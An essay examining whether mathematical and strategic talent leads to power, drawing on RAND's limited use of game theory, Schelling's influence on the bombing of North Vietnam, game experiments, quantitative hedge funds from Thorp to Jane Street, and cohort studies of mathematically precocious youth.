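If game theory mattered anywhere, it should have mattered at RAND, where the mathematician John Williams was keen to assemble a team of game theorists. O'Neill looked for the results and found almost no game models of international relations or grand strategy. RAND's models were about military tactics. Much of the other work that historians had cited as game theory was actually war games played by people, comparisons of weapons systems, or remarks likening diplomacy to poker. Some strategists drew up tables of payoffs but then guessed the probability of each enemy move and chose the best reply, although game theory was invented to avoid having to guess those probabilities.

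In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. According to O'Neill, the game's payoff table first appeared in 1965, in the work of Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace activist, after Russell had used the teenage dare as a metaphor for the arms race. O'Neill is especially critical on this point of Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy, which presents the table as a tool of the early analysts.

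Two counts support him. A 1971 survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, another strategic research centre, estimated that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and said he could count on one hand the pages that discussed concepts from game theory. His count is useful, but it covers Hudson and not RAND, and he was not neutral, because he was defending his colleagues against critics who disliked game theory.

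Other scholars see more influence. Freedman wrote that until the mid-1960s no serious strategist could do without matrices, and Zagare writes that game models "found wide currency among strategic analysts". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using game theory. O'Neill requires precise assumptions and a derivation of each side's best strategy, and by that standard his case is convincing. Rapoport had charged, more subtly, that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict led people to expect reasoning alone to solve nuclear dilemmas. If he was right, game theory had some influence through its prestige, even where nobody calculated anything.

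In RAND's most celebrated study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined where the Air Force should keep its bombers, and they used very little game theory. They measured the distances from each possible base to the targets, to good entry points through the enemy's defences, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack the base. Then they worked out how these distances together affected costs and losses.

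To take invented numbers, suppose a budget buys 1,000 bombers at bases near the Soviet Union, or only 600 in the United States, because bombers at home need tankers to refuel them. If a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of the forward bombers and 30 percent of those at home, 200 forward bombers would survive, compared with 420 at home, so the force that costs more per bomber is the better one. Albert Wohlstetter's group favoured keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force moved that way, but its commanders had other reasons to prefer home bases, so the study may not have been the only cause.

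In his 1983 history of the strategists, the journalist Fred Kaplan attributed Wohlstetter's worry about surprise attack to the influence of game theory, since it meant thinking about the enemy's best move. O'Neill replies that such thinking must be as old as warfare. Wohlstetter's calculation was mostly multiplication and subtraction, much like Blackett's work on convoys, and it depended on facts about aircraft and runways that the Air Force supplied.

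Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician. In a 1958 outline, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, he insisted that systems analysis, RAND's name for such studies, involved more than building models because it included the harder work of framing the right question. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, recalled that after nearly a decade in logic he resolved not to write about the methodology of social science, because he feared he would never learn any social science. He had found it too easy to publish applications of logic that might conceivably be relevant to somebody's research one day. His training in logic may have made him a more careful analyst, but he thought he became useful by learning about other things.

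### Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam

Thomas Schelling is a harder case, because he wrote about games and people in government listened to him. He was an economist who had learned his modelling from Keynesian theories of national income. In a 1958 paper for RAND, he asked how two countries that would both prefer peace might still go to war, each attacking because it feared the other was about to. He began with a game, then dropped it for a model of how each side's fear responds to the other's.

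In a simplified version, each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus k times the chance that the other side will attack. If both chances are p, then p = 0.01 + kp, so p = 0.01/(1 − k). The chance of attack is 2 percent when k is 0.5 and 10 percent when k is 0.9. When k reaches 1 there is no stable level, because each side's fear keeps raising the other's. The algebra is the same as for the Keynesian multiplier, which describes how one person's spending becomes another's income. Forces that can survive a surprise attack lower k, because a country that can still retaliate afterwards has less reason to strike early.

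The idea of stability spread quickly among strategists, partly because it justified deployments they already favoured. Schelling's model also implied that both sides might be safer without warning systems, which could raise false alarms. RAND's strategists thought warning was essential and did not take up that conclusion.

Schelling later had doubts about game theory's usefulness. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) said he had hoped that game theorists might turn towards applications in other fields, but now thought he had been mistaken. In a 2007 interview, he said he had learned more about strategic behaviour from ancient Greek history and from watching salesmanship than from studying game theory.

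Schelling's critics mainly blame him for Vietnam. He had written that war is a kind of bargaining and that "the power to hurt" is most useful while it is still a threat, because people will change their behaviour to avoid further pain. Kaplan claims in Slate that President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted this concept in early 1964, when they wanted to step up the pressure on North Vietnam. Schelling had a route to both men through John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, describes Schelling as an adviser to McNaughton, especially on the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign.

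The bombing campaign began on 2 March 1965. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025) reports that Johnson thought gradually increasing attacks might break the North's morale and end its support for the insurgency in the South. According to an essay by the historian Mark Clodfelter (NDU Press, 2015), the reasoning was that Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, was a rational man who must value his country's few factories, so he would stop helping the insurgents once he saw that the factories were in danger. Clodfelter calls the assumptions behind this "seriously flawed". Ho was quite possibly rational, but Johnson's planners misjudged his payoffs, because he cared far more about unifying Vietnam than about factories.

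Rolling Thunder lasted until the autumn of 1968. In his doctoral dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter finds that the campaign contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South. He also blames the political limits Johnson put on the bombing, so a defender of Schelling could say that nobody tested the idea fairly.

It isn't clear how much of the campaign came from Schelling's ideas. Johnson feared that heavier bombing would bring China into the war, which was reason enough to escalate slowly without any theory of bargaining. Schelling also reportedly told McNaughton that a bombing campaign should last no more than about three weeks, because if it hadn't worked by then, it never would. If he did say so, Johnson's government used the part of his thinking that suited it and ignored the warning for more than three years.

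Some accusations go further than the evidence. The sociologist Todd Gitlin was a student subject in one of Schelling's experiments in 1961. After three rounds both he and his opponent were ahead, so he proposed that they stop, and an assistant joked that they were "dividing up the world". Gitlin supposed that Schelling had learned from his other subjects that a harder line works, and he connected that lesson to Rolling Thunder and millions of deaths. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a political blog, calls this "remarkably unfair". That seems right, since the anecdote shows only that two students preferred to cooperate.

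### Do better reasoners win at games?

Experimenters can give the same game to many people, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War with cleverer advisers. For *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) recruited 780 students at the University of Arizona and tested their abstract reasoning with 60 visual puzzles. They split the students in each session into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, formed groups of three, and told everyone which half the other members of their group came from.

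Each group then played ten rounds of a guessing game. All three players chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all choose 0. But 0 can easily lose against real people. If the other two choose 50 and 20, a player who chooses 0 brings the target to about 16 and loses to the player who chose 20, whereas choosing 21 would have won.

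In the first round the stronger reasoners had no detectable advantage. They chose 42.9 on average and the others chose 43.6, and in mixed groups they earned only 11 cents more, which could easily be chance. They pulled ahead as they saw how the others played, and by the last round the gap was 79 cents. Over ten rounds in mixed groups, where average earnings were $20, they earned $3.56 more than their weaker opponents, or about a fifth more. In the final two rounds, groups of only stronger reasoners all chose 0 about 29 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for mixed groups and 13 percent for groups of weaker reasoners.

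Gill and Prowse also fitted a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. On average, the stronger reasoners adjusted to their opponents' ability, while the weaker ones didn't. Even so, the stronger reasoners in mixed groups earned $4.61 less than they would have with the best available approach, and the weaker ones earned $7.75 less. Among the 270 subjects who answered personality questionnaires, agreeable and emotionally stable people also chose lower numbers and earned more, although the effect of reasoning ability was about 75 percent larger.

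This is good evidence that reasoning ability helps in strategic games, at least among students playing for small sums. But the test measured general abstract reasoning, not mathematical skill, and we can infer little about someone like von Neumann from the difference between students in the upper and lower halves. The advantage also came from feedback. The players faced the same two opponents ten times and saw every number, while a president in a nuclear crisis is closer to a player in the first round, when the stronger reasoners gained almost nothing. The prize was also fixed, so a group of three strong reasoners earned exactly as much in total as three weak ones.

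Experiments with chess players are harder to interpret. They use the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass, and the total money grows with each pass. In the version below, each row shows what the players receive if the game ends at that point.

| Move | Who decides | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
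| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | – | $256 | $64 |

At move 6 the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so he should stop. Foreseeing this, the first player should stop at move 5 and take $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player should stop at once and take $4. Theorists call this backward induction, and chess players regularly use something similar.

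In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69 percent of the chess players they recruited at tournaments stopped at the first move, as did all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment as closely as they could at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 percent of first players stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did.

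Levitt and colleagues used a race to 100 to show that their players knew how to reason backwards. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57 percent of pairs, one player brought the total to 10 and then reached every later winning total. When players could add up to 10 instead of 9, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13 percent of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity. This small change to an unfamiliar problem made a large difference even for experts. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race, and none of the ten who moved first in the centipede game stopped on the first move.

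The conflict between the two chess studies remains unexplained. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing to draws or splitting prizes, but the players in the earlier study presumably had the same habits. Neither study measured intelligence. Gill and Prowse point out that the earlier study can't separate cleverness from practice at backward induction, because it compared chess players with students in a game that rewards that practice.

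Stopping at once isn't necessarily the smarter choice. A first player who passes at move 1 and plans to stop at move 3 gets $16 if his opponent passes and $2 if he doesn't. That beats a certain $4 on average if the opponent passes more than one time in seven. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten did, and first players who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average. However well a player reasons, he can't work out from the rules how often his opponent will pass, because that depends on the opponent. One grandmaster who reached the final move told the experimenters that he would have stopped against an enemy, but that this man was a friend he could trust.

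## Mathematicians in financial markets

In January 1961, the year Blackett remarked that card players had no use for game theory, the mathematician Edward Thorp announced a way to beat casinos at blackjack using ordinary probability. Unlike the chess players in the centipede game, a blackjack player doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do, because the dealer must take or refuse cards by fixed rules. Thorp later applied the same thinking to securities. Financial markets are probably where people come closest to turning abstract skill into resources without a political patron, because prices are already numbers and nobody needs a minister's approval to act on a calculation.

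### From card counting to hedge funds

Thorp's method works because the dealer doesn't return used cards to the deck until the next shuffle. From a full deck, a player gets a "natural", an ace with a ten or picture card, on 4.8 percent of hands. If ten low cards have been dealt and every ace, ten and picture card is still in the deck, the chance rises to 7.4 percent. The dealer gets more naturals too, but he pays one and a half times the stake for the player's and collects only the stake for his own. So the player bets little on most hands and much more when the remaining cards favour him.

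UCI Libraries' *Finding the Edge* (2021), the guide to an exhibition about Thorp, credits him with proving mathematically that card counting gives every player an edge. He still needed money to use the method, and two rich gamblers put up $10,000 for his first test of it in Nevada. He roughly doubled their money. He then published the method in *Beat the Dealer* (1962), and MoneyWeek's *Edward Thorp* recounts that most casinos barred him. They also began to use more decks and shuffle sooner.

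Exchanges don't usually turn away customers for winning, so Thorp moved to warrants, which give their owner the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. Suppose a warrant sells for $10 although a formula values it at $8, and its price moves 50 cents when the share moves $1. A trader borrows and sells 100 warrants and buys 50 shares. If the share rises by $1, he loses $50 on the warrants and gains $50 on the shares, so he doesn't have to predict which way the share will go. When the overpricing disappears, he keeps about $200. In practice the ratio between the two price moves keeps changing, so he has to keep adjusting his holdings.

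In 1969 Thorp started one of the first quantitative hedge funds, later called Princeton/Newport Partners, which made trades of this kind, at first mainly in convertible bonds. A hedge fund is a private fund for wealthy investors that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The Los Angeles Times' *From Blackjack to the Market, He Mainly Loves the Challenge* reported, while the fund was still open, that it had gained just under 20 percent a year with only four losing months in 219. The investment blog 7 Circles' *Ed Thorp* gives 19.1 percent a year before fees and 15.1 percent after, with three losing months over the fund's whole life. Either count would be remarkable, but one is wrong, because the total number of losing months can't fall over time.

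Long runs of winning months are weaker evidence of skill than they look, because some strategies earn a little almost every month until they lose everything. Thorp's fund passed a harder test in October 1987, when it lost almost nothing as American shares fell by more than a fifth in one day. Two months later, federal agents raided its office in Princeton. Prosecutors charged several of Thorp's colleagues there with racketeering. They never charged Thorp, who worked in California, but he lost his firm when the fund closed. An appeals court later overturned the racketeering convictions.

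He also learned that a correct calculation can do little without authority. In 1991 he examined the records of a client who had invested with Bernard Madoff and concluded that Madoff was inventing trades. The client could act on this, but *Beating the odds* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) notes that the rest of the world did not find out until 17 years later.

### A small edge, repeated

James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, made far more money than Thorp. Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm with Peter Brown, reportedly told a friend that it was right on about 50.75 percent of its trades. A simplified example that treats all trades as the same size shows why such a small edge can be enough.

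Suppose a gambler wins or loses one unit on each bet and wins 50.75 percent of the time. His expected gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 units. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is almost 1 for a single bet. Over n independent bets, the expected gain grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. After 10,000 bets, he expects to be 150 units ahead, with a standard deviation of about 100, and has about a 7 percent chance of being behind. After a million bets, he expects to be 15,000 units ahead, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the chance of a loss is negligible.

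All this depends on the bets being independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is n(1 + (n − 1)ρ) instead of n. Even a correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice between any two trades, ruins the result:

| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation, independent | Chance of a loss | Standard deviation, correlation 0.001 | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
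| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 7% | 332 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | almost none | 31,600 | 32% |

With the correlation, making a hundred times as many bets hardly makes the gambler safer. So a trader with a small edge has to find bets that differ from one another, which is much harder than finding more bets.

Trading costs matter just as much. The edge is worth 1.5 percent of each stake, so a cost of 1 percent takes two thirds of it. The percentage cost also rises with the size of the bet, because a large buyer pushes up the price he pays. If it is 0.5 percent on a $1 million stake and rises in proportion to the stake, bets of $1 million and $2 million both earn $10,000 on average, and a $3 million bet earns nothing. The trader's most profitable stake is $1.5 million, so he has no profitable use for more money.

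Even a gambler with an edge can ruin himself by betting too much. Thorp had learned from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. For bets that pay even money, Kelly's rule is to stake a share of one's capital equal to the edge, here 1.5 percent. Suppose three gamblers make the same predictions on 10,000 independent bets, and so are right equally often, but stake different shares of their capital each time. The one who stakes 1.5 percent will typically triple his money, the one who stakes 3 percent will typically end up about where he began, and the one who stakes 4.5 percent will typically lose about 97 percent of his money.

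### The Medallion fund

Simons was a distinguished geometer who had also broken codes for the American government. He lost that job in 1968 after publicly opposing the Vietnam War. Ten years later he left his chair at Stony Brook University to trade, and in 1988 Renaissance opened its main fund, Medallion.

The fund did badly at first. According to the blog Of Dollars And Data, it returned 9 percent after fees in 1988, when American shares returned more than 16 percent, and lost 4 percent in 1989, when they returned more than 30 percent. Simons's partner James Ax, a prize-winning number theorist, sold his stake and left in 1989, and Simons had Elwyn Berlekamp redesign the trading system. Berlekamp was a game theorist who had once been Kelly's assistant. He favoured shorter trades, which let the fund make many more bets a year. In 1990 it returned 55 percent after fees.

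Medallion's returns became public in Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book on Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor who then analysed them, told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it" (*Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*). CXO Advisory reports his figures for 1988 to 2018 as an average annual return of 66.1 percent before fees and 39.2 percent after. The gap is large because Renaissance charged investors 5 percent of their money each year and, in later years, 44 percent of the profits (Duprey 2026, *The Greatest Fund Ever?*). The fund lost money after fees in 1989, so Duprey's claim that it never had a losing year is true only before fees.

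Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's returns, even if one picks it as the best of many thousands of funds. Its annual returns before fees had a standard deviation of 31.7 points. If its true average had been 10 percent, about what shares returned, chance would typically move a 31-year average by 31.7/√31, or roughly 6 points. Medallion's average was 56 points above that 10 percent. The result depends on Zuckerman's figures, which Cornell didn't audit, but Simons's fortune and the firm's later tax bill suggest the profits were real.

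Cornell also calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's rate before fees would have become $398.7 million. Nobody could have earned that, since at the same rate $10 million would have become about $40 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2018. *Renaissance*, on the blog 7 Circles, says that Medallion is open only to employees and appears to pay out large sums every year to keep its size constant, which is what a trader facing the costs described above should do.

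Renaissance's funds for outsiders show how returns change when the firm has more money to invest. In 2016, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), they returned 21.5 and 10.7 percent, while Medallion returned 25 percent after much higher fees. The difference was far greater in 2020, when Medallion gained about 76 percent before fees and the two outside funds lost roughly a fifth and a third. The same firm employed the same kind of mathematicians for all three funds, so their skill can't explain the difference.

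### What else the firm needed

Simons, Ax and their early colleague Leonard Baum, a pioneer of the statistics of hidden patterns, were outstanding mathematicians throughout the 1980s, but their trading results were mediocre, so mathematical talent wasn't enough. The firm also spent years collecting and cleaning price records before others thought the records were worth having. Employees copied some of them out by hand.

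In 1993 Simons hired Mercer and Brown from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition. PWL Capital (2020) dates Medallion's rise to 1995, when they "conquered stocks". They nearly failed. Zuckerman describes how their system kept losing money until a young programmer, David Magerman, noticed that one line of code contained an old, fixed value for the American share index, a mistake that skill in geometry doesn't help much in finding.

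Renaissance's management also mattered. The firm recruited scientists rather than bankers, gave them shares in the fund, and had everyone work on a single trading system. PWL Capital adds that employees are legally bound to secrecy, which helps keep its methods from rivals. Duprey reports that returns before fees rose from 62 percent a year to between 75 and 80 percent after Simons stepped back in 2010, and concludes that the system outlasts any one manager. Faster computers may explain part of the rise, but the fund didn't need Simons's own calculations.

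Patel would expect power to come from an organisation that many people trust, and by the 2000s Renaissance was one. But it grew out of trading profits, and nobody had to elect or appoint Simons. Of the cases so far, his is the hardest to reconcile with the view that calculation alone gives a person no power.

Nobody has a good count of the people who tried the same thing and failed. Hedge funds report to databases voluntarily, and many stop when they do badly. Studies in the 1990s and 2000s found that roughly one fund in ten disappeared from the databases each year, and at that rate only about a third would remain after ten years. These figures cover hedge funds of every kind, though, and some of the missing funds had stopped reporting without closing.

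A successful strategy can also attract imitators until different funds' trades are no longer independent. In August 2007 many quantitative funds held similar shares, and when one or more of them began to sell, the rest lost money too. A Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30 percent in a week.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had partners with better academic credentials in finance than Renaissance ever had. The bond trader John Meriwether founded it in 1994, and his partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (Congressional Research Service, 1999) attributes the fund's strategy to such economists and to "legendary" Wall Street traders. In 1995 and 1996 the fund returned more than 40 percent a year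 after fees.

LTCM typically bet that the prices of two nearly identical securities would converge. The newest American government bond, for example, usually costs slightly more than one issued a few months earlier. LTCM would buy the older bond, sell the newer one short and wait for the gap to close. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed to make larger trades. At the end of 1997 it held about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a 4 percent loss on those assets would have eliminated that capital.

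In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors everywhere wanted the safest and most easily sold securities. The gaps widened in many markets at once, so trades that had seemed unrelated lost money together. The Congressional Research Service observes that a position people thought safe may prove highly risky in a market crisis. The fund had begun the year with about $4.8 billion of its own capital, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*, and by late September it had lost almost all of it.

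The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing a wider collapse, brought the fund's creditors together. James Leach, the committee chairman at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, said it had taken this intervention and 14 banks to keep the fund solvent. The banks put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of the fund. They later sold its holdings at a small profit. Many of the partners' judgements about prices may therefore have been right, but lenders can demand their money before a correct prediction comes true.

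The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that excessive borrowing was the main problem for policy. The partners chose to borrow that much, but the General Accounting Office found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that weak checks by banks and brokers had allowed the fund to grow too large. The partners' fame probably weakened those checks. In Kelly's terms, they had bet far too much. Thorp, who had turned down a chance to invest with them, knew that danger well.

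For a few weeks, a few hundred people at a fund in Connecticut had an enormous effect on the stability of the world's financial system. They could not control that effect, and their creditors decided what happened to the fund.

### Trading firms in 2026

Jane Street, a New York trading firm founded in 2000 that recruits many mathematicians, now earns more from trading than several of the best-known banks. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* (2026) puts its net trading revenue at $39.6 billion for 2025, a Wall Street record, and at more than $40 billion for the first seven months of 2026. It made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). The revenue includes gains on its stakes in AI companies, so not all of it comes from calculation.

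The seven-month figure also includes a loss of about $15 billion in July, the firm's first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The rest came largely from Asian shares unrelated to AI. According to a memo obtained by Reuters and relayed in Chinese by Wallstreetcn's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, the losses came largely from one set of trades that had done very well in the second quarter. Correlated bets are still a problem after sixty years of better theory and computers.

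Situational Awareness fell 67 percent in the same month. *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (News Anyway, 2026), citing CNBC, says the fund's borrowing had reportedly reached 400 percent and that it sold much of its portfolio at a discount to Citadel, a larger firm. Aschenbrenner had bet on a forecast about AI rather than on thousands of small calculations, but his lenders forced him to sell, in much the same way that LTCM's creditors had taken over that fund. Citadel had cash when he needed it, and its equities fund gained 14.2 percent in July.

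Other quantitative funds had a better year. By the end of October, Renaissance's two outside funds were up 12.3 and 22.4 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. One year's ranking is weak evidence about the value of mathematics, though. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026) reports that the quantitative firm AQR gained 19.6 percent, while a fund that bets on corporate events gained 45 percent. Bridgewater's main fund gained 34 percent, and its machine-learning fund gained 11 percent.

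Jane Street's most serious dispute with a government is in India. On 3 July 2025 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), temporarily barred the firm from trading there and ordered it to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) in alleged unlawful gains. According to the New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), Sebi alleges that on 21 days when options expired, the firm traded shares and futures heavily enough to move an index of bank stocks or a broader one. Sebi says the firm lost money on those trades but made much more on options whose value depended on the index.

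Sebi says Jane Street gained 443.6 billion rupees on index options between January 2023 and March 2025 and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures. Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of two linked assets and selling the other. An arbitrageur also expects to lose on one side when he gains on the other, so the pattern doesn't prove manipulation. Sebi has to show that the firm moved the index on purpose. Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025) reports that another Sebi department had studied the same trading in December 2024 and found no reason to investigate further.

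Jane Street deposited the money, and Sebi lifted the ban within weeks. The firm then asked a tribunal to make Sebi hand over more documents. Sebi's lawyer replied that the order would probably lapse if Jane Street could explain its trades satisfactorily (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal finished hearing arguments about the documents and put off its ruling (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). More than a year after the original order, nobody has decided whether the firm engaged in manipulation.

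Sebi had a political reason to act as well as a legal one. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* (2025) cites Sebi's own research, which found that 91 percent of individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money in the 2025 financial year, more than a trillion rupees in total. A trader who profits from other people's mistakes needs the government to let him continue, just as Thorp needed casinos to let him play.

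### From trading profits to politics

A fortune is a form of power because its owner controls large resources. When Simons died in May 2024, Forbes estimated his fortune at about $31 billion. His foundation had by then given billions of dollars to mathematics and science, which gave him an influence over which research went ahead that his theorems alone had never given him.

Simons and Mercer also gave heavily to politicians. In the 2016 American elections each gave roughly $25 million, Simons to Democrats and Mercer to Republicans. Both owed their fortunes to the same fund, and much of their political spending offset the other's. Mercer first backed Ted Cruz for the Republican nomination, which Cruz lost to Donald Trump.

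The stronger evidence of Mercer's influence is that people whose organizations he had funded went on to run Trump's campaign. He had put money into Breitbart News, the website that Steve Bannon ran, and into Cambridge Analytica, a firm that offered to target voters using personal data. Kellyanne Conway had led the Mercer-funded group that supported Cruz. In August 2016, after Mercer and his daughter Rebekah had switched their support to Trump, Trump made Bannon his campaign's chief executive and Conway its manager. Rebekah Mercer later joined the committee that helped choose the new government.

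The Mercers probably influenced who ran Trump's campaign, but nobody can credit his victory to one donor. He won by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so almost anything could have made the difference. Once Mercer had the money, his influence didn't depend on mathematics. Sheldon Adelson, who made his fortune from casinos, and his wife gave about three times as much as Mercer that year.

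Mercer's influence also had limits where his own interests were concerned. Renaissance had arranged for banks to hold Medallion's shares on paper, which let its owners report profits from very short trades as long-term gains, taxed at a lower rate. The tax authorities challenged this, and the dispute continued throughout Trump's first term. In 2021, current and former Renaissance executives, including Mercer and Simons, agreed to pay as much as $7 billion.

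## What becomes of mathematically gifted people on average

Cohort studies follow everyone in a group chosen at a young age, so they can help show how often mathematical skill leads to wealth or power, which the careers of Simons and Mercer can't.

The psychologist Julian Stanley began such a study in 1971, when he founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University. He gave thirteen-year-olds the SAT, the American university admissions exam usually taken at about seventeen. A harder test can distinguish very good pupils from extraordinary ones, since both groups get almost every question right on a test written for their age.

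### From thirteen to fifty

*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,037 men and 613 women whom SMPY had identified in the 1970s as being in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. By about the age of fifty, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 2.3 percent were top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies. More than nine in ten were in none of these groups. About 72 percent of the people SMPY approached replied, and those with successful careers may have been more likely to reply.

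The number of executives among the 1,650 participants falls from 38 to about 11, or 0.7 percent, under a stricter definition that includes only the Fortune 500 (the 500 American companies with the highest revenue). If each of these companies has twenty top executives, there are 10,000 of them, compared with some 86 million Americans in their forties and fifties. On that rough assumption, SMPY's participants still reached these posts more than fifty times as often as other people their age.

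In the early 1980s, SMPY also identified a much rarer group, whose scores in mathematical or verbal reasoning put them in the top 1 in 10,000. *Who Rises to the Top?* traced 320 of them to age 38 and reports that many had been given responsibility for critical decisions about organisations and people's well-being. SMPY surveyed the group again at about fifty, so it can be compared with the two older groups. The percentages below combine men and women.

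| Group | People | Tenured at a research university | Lawyer at a major firm, or medical leader | Top executive, Fortune 500 | Senior government official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1,159 | 3.4% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 491 | 5.1% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 334 | 10.8% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The share with any of these posts rises from 11 percent to 14 and then 20 percent, so more ability goes with more success even among exceptional people. But most of the increase is in professors, who usually control little beyond their own research. The share of top executives also rises, probably not by chance, since the smallest group has 8 and the largest has only 6. The share of government officials falls, but this may be chance because the smallest group has only 4. The government category also starts at a grade that thousands of civil servants hold,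 so it doesn't measure how many people govern.

Research grants give scientists some control over resources. The 1,650 older participants had received $358 million in grants, but two thirds of the money went to about 22 men with grants from the National Institutes of Health, so the typical participant controlled none of it.

Income rises only weakly with ability at this level. Men in the top 1 in 100 had a median income of $140,000, about three times the American median for men their age. Men in the top 1 in 10,000 had a median of $170,000 five years later, only about 14 percent more after inflation, although their scores were a hundred times rarer. Medians don't show what happens to the few who do best, but these suggest that exceptional talent brings most people little more than a comfortable life.

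None of this shows that mathematical ability caused the participants' success. Their families had put them forward for a talent search, many had educated parents, and SMPY helped some move through school faster. The study also followed 525 students identified in 1992 at leading American doctoral programmes in science, engineering and mathematics. Their ability was roughly that of the top 1 in 200, yet by age fifty about 19 percent held posts like those in the table, almost the same share as in the top 1 in 10,000. Their training, interests and determination apparently made up for the difference in scores.

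### What they wanted

SMPY also asked its participants what made life worth living. In the oldest group, 60 percent of men and 69 percent of women mentioned their family, while only 12 and 14 percent mentioned work. Over the previous fifteen years, men in the two older groups had spent an average of 51 hours a week on their careers and women 40. Even in their ideal job, 30 percent of these women and 7 percent of the men would have worked less than 40 hours a week, which few people who run large organisations do.

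Men cared more than women about making an impact and earning a high income, and agreed more strongly that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. Women cared more about part-time work, their communities and close relationships. Men and women cared roughly equally about improving the human condition.

These answers are compatible with LeCun's belief that very intelligent people have no special wish to dominate, but they don't establish it. Most people of ordinary ability would probably put family before work too, and the differences between men and women resemble those in the general population. A person can also value family above everything and still want to run a bank. And people of fifty have had time to adjust their ambitions to what they achieved, so some who say they never cared about high office may have cared a good deal at twenty-five.

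### Olympiad contestants and where they came from

Nearly all of SMPY's participants grew up in one rich country. The International Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, is an annual contest in which teams of school pupils from around the world attempt the same six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, regardless of what they did later.

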